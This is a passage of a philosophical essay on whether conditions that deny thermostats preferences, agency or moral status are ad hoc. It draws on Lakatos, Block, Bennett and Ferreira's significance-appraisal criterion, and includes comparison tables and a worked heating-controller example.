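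Lakatos later applied similar ideas to science. The teaching page *Imre Lakatos* explains that he divided a theory into a hard core of basic assumptions and a protective belt of "ad hoc" hypotheses, literally ones "produced for the occasion". For nearly 2,000 years, astronomers used such hypotheses to defend the view that everything in the heavens moves in circles. Any condition added because of thermostats is ad hoc in this literal sense, but that alone is not a fault. Allan explains in *Imre Lakatos* that Lakatos later counted it against a theory if people had arrived at it through ad hoc changes that reduced its content.

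The discovery of Neptune shows that a hypothesis introduced to solve one problem need not be ad hoc. To explain the odd motion of Uranus, astronomers supposed that there was another planet and calculated where it should be, which also let observers work out where to point their telescopes. Similarly, a condition on preference can settle cases that nobody had in mind when it was proposed. "The system must have learned its response" gives an answer for the float valve in a cistern, a sunflower and a rat, while "anything that acts to restore a target has a preference, except a thermostat" doesn't settle even the case of the float valve.

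### Too broad or too narrow

In his 1978 paper "Troubles with Functionalism", Ned Block argued that attempts to tighten a theory of mind tend to make it exclude too much. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states. Block imagined the people of China using two-way radios to play the roles of the neurons in someone's brain and control an artificial body for an hour. This system would be organised like a mind, but he doubted that it would feel anything. He called a theory that attributes minds to such systems "liberal".

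A functionalist could exclude the radio network by basing the definition on the details of human psychology. That definition would also exclude Martians who behaved as we do but whose minds worked differently, a fault Block called "chauvinism". He found the same difficulty in describing a mind's inputs and outputs. If the description mentions human nerves and limbs, it excludes creatures with other bodies. If it is more abstract, a rich man might be able to manipulate the economy of Bolivia to fit it.

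Theories of desire can include too much or too little. A theory that requires only a disposition to bring something about includes the thermostat, while Humberstone's excludes the thermostat but seems to exclude rats too. Block doubted that any description of inputs and outputs could avoid both faults, but he didn't prove that no condition could. Anyone who adds a condition should check it against the things it ought to include as well as against thermostats.

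### Complexity as a placeholder

People often appeal to complexity when they want a condition of this kind. *Complexity is a cop-out* accuses functionalists in particular of stopping there, and its writer admits to having done so. The essay distinguishes two readings of "too simple to matter". On the *de dicto* reading, complexity itself makes a thing matter, a claim the writer doesn't attribute to any philosopher. On the *de re* reading, which the writer thinks is probably true, only complex things have some property P that is necessary for mattering. Anyone who says this without identifying P and explaining why it is important is in the same position as Helmut, who dismissed a brown-eyed man because everyone he already cared about had blue eyes.

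Someone who has no idea how chess programs work can still be sure that a three-line program won't beat a grandmaster, because they know what winning at chess is and so have some idea of how much a program must do to win. We have no comparable grasp of P, so the same kind of reasoning doesn't let us conclude that a thermostat lacks it. We are reasoning like Helmut if our only reason for thinking that P requires complexity is that everyone we already care about is complex.

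The charge that excluding thermostats is ad hoc is especially hard for the essay's writer to answer. The most natural way to identify what matters is to attend to one's own pain and think, "that". The writer leans towards illusionism about consciousness and suspects that it rules this method out. Without the method, the writer can't see why anyone should care whether a thermostat has a survival instinct, a language or an evolutionary history. A person who isn't an illusionist can still appeal to experience, so the charge is much less damaging to sentientists.

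### Clear cases as evidence

A defender of the added conditions can say that it is legitimate to start from a verdict. In 1955 Nelson Goodman argued that people justify rules of inference by checking them against the inferences they accept, and particular inferences by checking them against the rules. When the two conflict, people revise whichever they are less willing to keep. John Rawls applied this method to ethics and called its end point reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles and considered judgements agree.

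Philosophers have long used counterexamples to refine their accounts of knowledge. Suppose someone reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true, and she has good reason for it, but most people would say that she doesn't know the time. So knowledge seems to require more than a true belief with good reasons. It would be ad hoc to add that the clock must be running. A more useful condition is that the belief must not depend on a false assumption, which also applies to cases without clocks. The stopped clock prompted this condition, but that doesn't make the condition ad hoc.

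Someone who judges that a thermostat wants nothing also has a negative case to learn from, so the comparison with Helmut fails here. Helmut had met only people who mattered, and he generalised from a feature they shared. He had no independent reason to judge that the brown-eyed man didn't matter.

This defence works better for preference than for moral status. "Prefer" is a common word, and the clear cases help to fix its meaning, but common use doesn't settle whom we should care about. Into the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they believed that newborns felt little pain. Reflective equilibrium allows for such mistakes, since it lets people revise their judgements, but it doesn't guard against them when people are confident and have no reason to reconsider.

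A theorist can also exclude thermostats without relying on any verdict about them. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, require an agent to be able to model the world, use the model to compare the likely results of different actions, and reliably take the best one. They mention a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that classifies a thermostat as a "simple reflex agent", the most basic kind of agent. They don't call this classification mistaken, and they allow that different fields may need different concepts. They require more of an agent because they want to know whether a purely quantum system could deliberate as people do. Their requirements are principled because they suit the purpose of that inquiry, but only for that purpose.

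### How firm the verdict is

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) uses the thermostat to argue that behaviour alone can't define agency, on the grounds that most people, intuitively, would not want to call a thermostat a true agent. That is probably right about most people, but their intuition can support a condition on agency only as far as there is reason to trust it. McCarthy, Dennett and Tomasik all thought carefully about the thermostat, and each was willing to grant it something.

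Experiments suggest that people attribute wants freely, and not always because of how a thing works inside. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle. Almost everyone described the shapes as characters who chased, fought or hid. In 2010 Adam Waytz and colleagues reported that people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more inclined to say that the computer seemed to have beliefs and desires. A thermostat hardly moves and is very predictable, so people might deny that it wants anything partly because it is uninteresting to watch, which is a poor reason for excluding it.

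In the same year, Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery asked philosophers and people without training in philosophy about a simple robot that sorted coloured boxes. Those without training tended to say that the robot saw red but denied that it felt pain, while philosophers tended to deny both. This suggests that most people and most philosophers may judge simple machines differently. It also suggests that people are more reluctant to attribute pain than perception, so they may be surer that a thermostat has no moral status than that it wants nothing.

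None of this shows that the verdict is wrong. People who say that a computer wants something may be speaking loosely, and anyone who described Heider and Simmel's triangles as fighting presumably knew that they were drawings. A verdict is also more trustworthy if we can explain it by something relevant, as Bennett tries to do. He suggests that people find it wrong to talk of a thermostat's wants because they are sure that such talk doesn't unify anything a thermostat does. If he is right, people are responding to the structure of the device's behaviour and not to its dullness. We can't tell from the verdict alone which explanation is correct, but an experiment could help by comparing people's verdicts on a thermostat and on an equally dull machine that has many means to its end.

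### Four tests for a condition

The arguments so far suggest four tests for a condition that excludes thermostats:

- Someone should have a reason to accept it even if thermostats had never existed.
- It should give the right answers about other things, including those it ought to include.
- It should have a clear connection with preference, or with moral status, depending on which it is meant to explain.
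- An engineer should not be able to satisfy it by adding a trivial part to a thermostat.

In the test about trivial additions, a small added part lets a thermostat satisfy the proposed condition. If the condition is correct, that part makes a large difference, and our surprise doesn't count against it. But if people find the improved device just as absurd a candidate as the original, the condition has not captured their objection.

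The table applies each condition to six cases. The learning thermostat learns by trial and error how to hold a temperature someone else chose. The frost guard is the thermostat whose own circuit cracks if its box gets too cold. The last column gives a small addition that would let an ordinary thermostat meet the condition.

| Condition | Dial thermostat | Learning thermostat | Frost guard | Bacterium | Lizard | Person who can no longer learn | Small addition that would meet it |
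|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many means to one end (Bennett) | No | No | No | Borderline | Yes | Yes | Wind and sun sensors, each with its own response |
| Representation (Dretske) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None needed |
| Representation (Fodor) | No | No | No | No | Probably | Yes | No trivial one; it must recognise things like shivering people |
| Learning from reward | No | Yes | No | Probably not | Yes | No | A cheap chip |
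| Adaptive target | No | No | No | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | A damp sensor that raises the set point |
| Self-maintenance | No | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | A fragile circuit and a cold place, if protecting parts is enough |
| Consciousness | Presumably not | Presumably not | Presumably not | Unclear | Probably | Yes | Unknown |

Most of these conditions have a rationale that doesn't mention thermostats. Bennett wanted to know when we may explain an animal's movements by its wants, and Jonas wanted to know what sets living things apart. The weaknesses arise mostly when theorists apply one condition to both preference and moral status. Having many means to a goal is relevant to preference, if the point of attributing preferences is to explain behaviour, but it has no obvious relevance to moral status. Consciousness is much more clearly connected with moral status than with preference. So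 a theorist may have a principled reason to deny a thermostat moral status and only a weak one to deny that it prefers 20 °C, or the reverse.

To get every answer in the table to look right, someone could require many means, an adaptive target and self-maintenance together, which would exclude all three devices while keeping the lizard and the person. That would repeat Delta's mistake unless there was some reason why these three conditions belong together.

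### Cases that divide the conditions

If desire requires learning from reward, a learning thermostat has desires and a person who can no longer learn does not. Many people would reject both conclusions. A defender could reply that the person's brain may still contain states whose function is to drive learning, even though they no longer do it, just as a heart that has stopped pumping is still a heart because its function is to pump. Biologists already talk about organs this way, so the reply isn't merely a device for saving the theory. But by the same reasoning, a learning thermostat would presumably keep its desire if an engineer switched off its learning.

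A defender could instead exclude the learning thermostat because its reward comes from someone else. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that a program whose reward function comes from an engineer can hardly have agency of its own, because its norms are "borrowed". It also points out a regress, since Keramati and Gutkin explain reward by departures from set points, and theorists then attribute the set points to evolution. Neither the desert iguana nor the thermostat chose its set point (38.5 °C and 20 °C). A defender who excludes the thermostat because its target is borrowed must therefore explain why an inherited target doesn't also exclude the iguana.

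*Illuminating the Three Dogmas* appeals to the survival and replication that evolution presupposes, and defines agency by self-persistence through replication. This definition may well help explain how agency began, which is the paper's subject. But replication would be a poor condition on preference, since a sterile mule has no offspring and still wants water.

A defender of the self-maintenance criterion can exclude the frost guard by requiring a self-maintaining system to produce its own parts. Maturana and Varela arrived at this requirement by studying cells, and no simple addition would allow a thermostat to meet it. The requirement's connection with preference is harder to see. Suppose doctors gradually replaced a woman's body with parts that never wore out or needed energy from food, while she went on talking, making plans and complaining about the cold. She would no longer rebuild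 herself, but few people would conclude that she had stopped wanting things. Self-maintenance might therefore explain why animals came to have wants without being part of what wanting is.

Even the lizard's place in the table depends on which behaviour we consider. A single rule covers how the iguana shuttled in the chamber with one end at 50 °C, so on Bennett's condition the experiment gives us no reason to say that the iguana wanted to be at 38 °C. We have a reason only because lizards elsewhere also bask, flatten their bodies towards the sun, pant and go underground. On this condition, a researcher who had seen only the chamber would have had no more reason to attribute a want to the lizard than to a thermostat. That result is sensible if the condition is a test for evidence of a want, but stranger if it is meant to define what a want is.

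The conditions give almost every possible answer about the bacterium, and people have no settled view that could decide between them. It then seems better to choose a condition for other reasons and accept what follows, as Khadangi does. His conditions may be wrong, but the fact that he accepts an unexpected result suggests that he didn't choose them just to match his existing opinions.

Consciousness seems to do best, because none of its answers is clearly wrong. But its row partly restates the common verdict, so agreement with that verdict can't count much in its favour. We wrote "presumably not" because a thermostat has so little in common with the beings we are sure are conscious, not because we applied an established theory. The small network argument suggests that several such theories would imply "yes" for the dial thermostat.

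### Significance appraisal

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a September preprint, proposes a condition that the earlier sections didn't consider. Ferreira wants a framework for personal assistants that stay with someone all day. Such an assistant might receive a critical warning from a system at work, family messages about a school event and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. It would have to judge which matters most, and whether to interrupt, wait or stay silent. The framework is theoretical, and Ferreira reports no experiments.

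He counts a system as an agent only if it has five features, at least in part:

- standing intent, a commitment that persists over time
- situated perception of its circumstances
- significance appraisal, an assessment of how much the situation matters
- constrained selection, a choice among the actions open to it within limits
- feedback with revision, so that results change what it does later

To earn even partial credit for appraisal, a system must go beyond its present input, for instance by using a memory or predicting the effects of an action. It must also weigh how much the situation matters, not just test a fixed rule. The thermostat does neither, because it only compares the temperature with a set point. Ferreira therefore calls it a "delegated system", meaning that someone has given it a task but it isn't an agent.

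The need to decide when to interrupt someone gives a reason for this condition beyond excluding thermostats, and the condition has consequences that will surprise some readers. Ferreira denies that a chatbot without lasting memory is an agent, since its judgements depend only on the current conversation. A similar assistant that remembers earlier conversations and weighs the effects of using its tools does qualify, as does a program that learns a game by playing against itself.

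Ferreira's treatment of the set point looks more like monster-barring. A thermostat stores its set point, so it might seem to go beyond its present input. Ferreira adds that keeping the threshold in memory is not enough. His reason is that a bare comparison neither adds to the evaluation nor weighs anything. But the distinction then depends entirely on what counts as weighing, and a slightly better thermostat can weigh things too.

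In the room from the earlier calculations, the window is shut, the temperature is 19 °C, and it is 5 °C outside. Once an hour, the controller turns the heater on or off. It predicts that the room will be at 17.7 °C in an hour with the heater off and at 20.5 °C with it on. For each option, it multiplies the predicted distance from 20 °C by 1 if someone is at home and by 0.2 if nobody is. It then adds 1 to the heater-on option for the cost of fuel and selects the option with the lower total.

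| | Total with heater off | Total with heater on | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is at home | 2.33 | 0.52 + 1 = 1.52 | Heats |
| Nobody is at home | 0.47 | 0.10 + 1 = 1.10 | Waits |

This controller uses a record of who is at home and a prediction about the room, and its totals come in degrees. It seems to earn at least partial credit for appraisal. That credit would make the controller an agent if the ordinary thermostat already has the other four features in part, as Ferreira's scores suggest. He gives the thermostat 22 per cent on nine general features, which is what four half-marks would produce, and he excludes it because it lacks appraisal.

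Ferreira could reply that the controller still follows a fixed rule, just with more arithmetic. But a game-playing program also follows a fixed rule once its training ends, and so does an assistant that calculates how urgent a message is. To exclude the controller and keep these, he would need to say how rich an appraisal must be. Or he could accept the controller as a very limited kind of agent. That would do little harm to his project, since he wants to classify and design assistants, and he states that his claims about affect concern function, not feeling.

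The controller also comes close to meeting the conditions that Adlam and colleagues set for agency. It models the room, compares two actions and takes the better one. If it estimated the room's heat loss from past readings, it would also build part of its own model. Adlam and colleagues could accept this result too, because they never set out to exclude thermostats. It becomes a problem only if someone uses either set of conditions to explain why a thermostat has no preferences or doesn't matter morally, because we owe this controller no more moral consideration than a simple dial thermostat.
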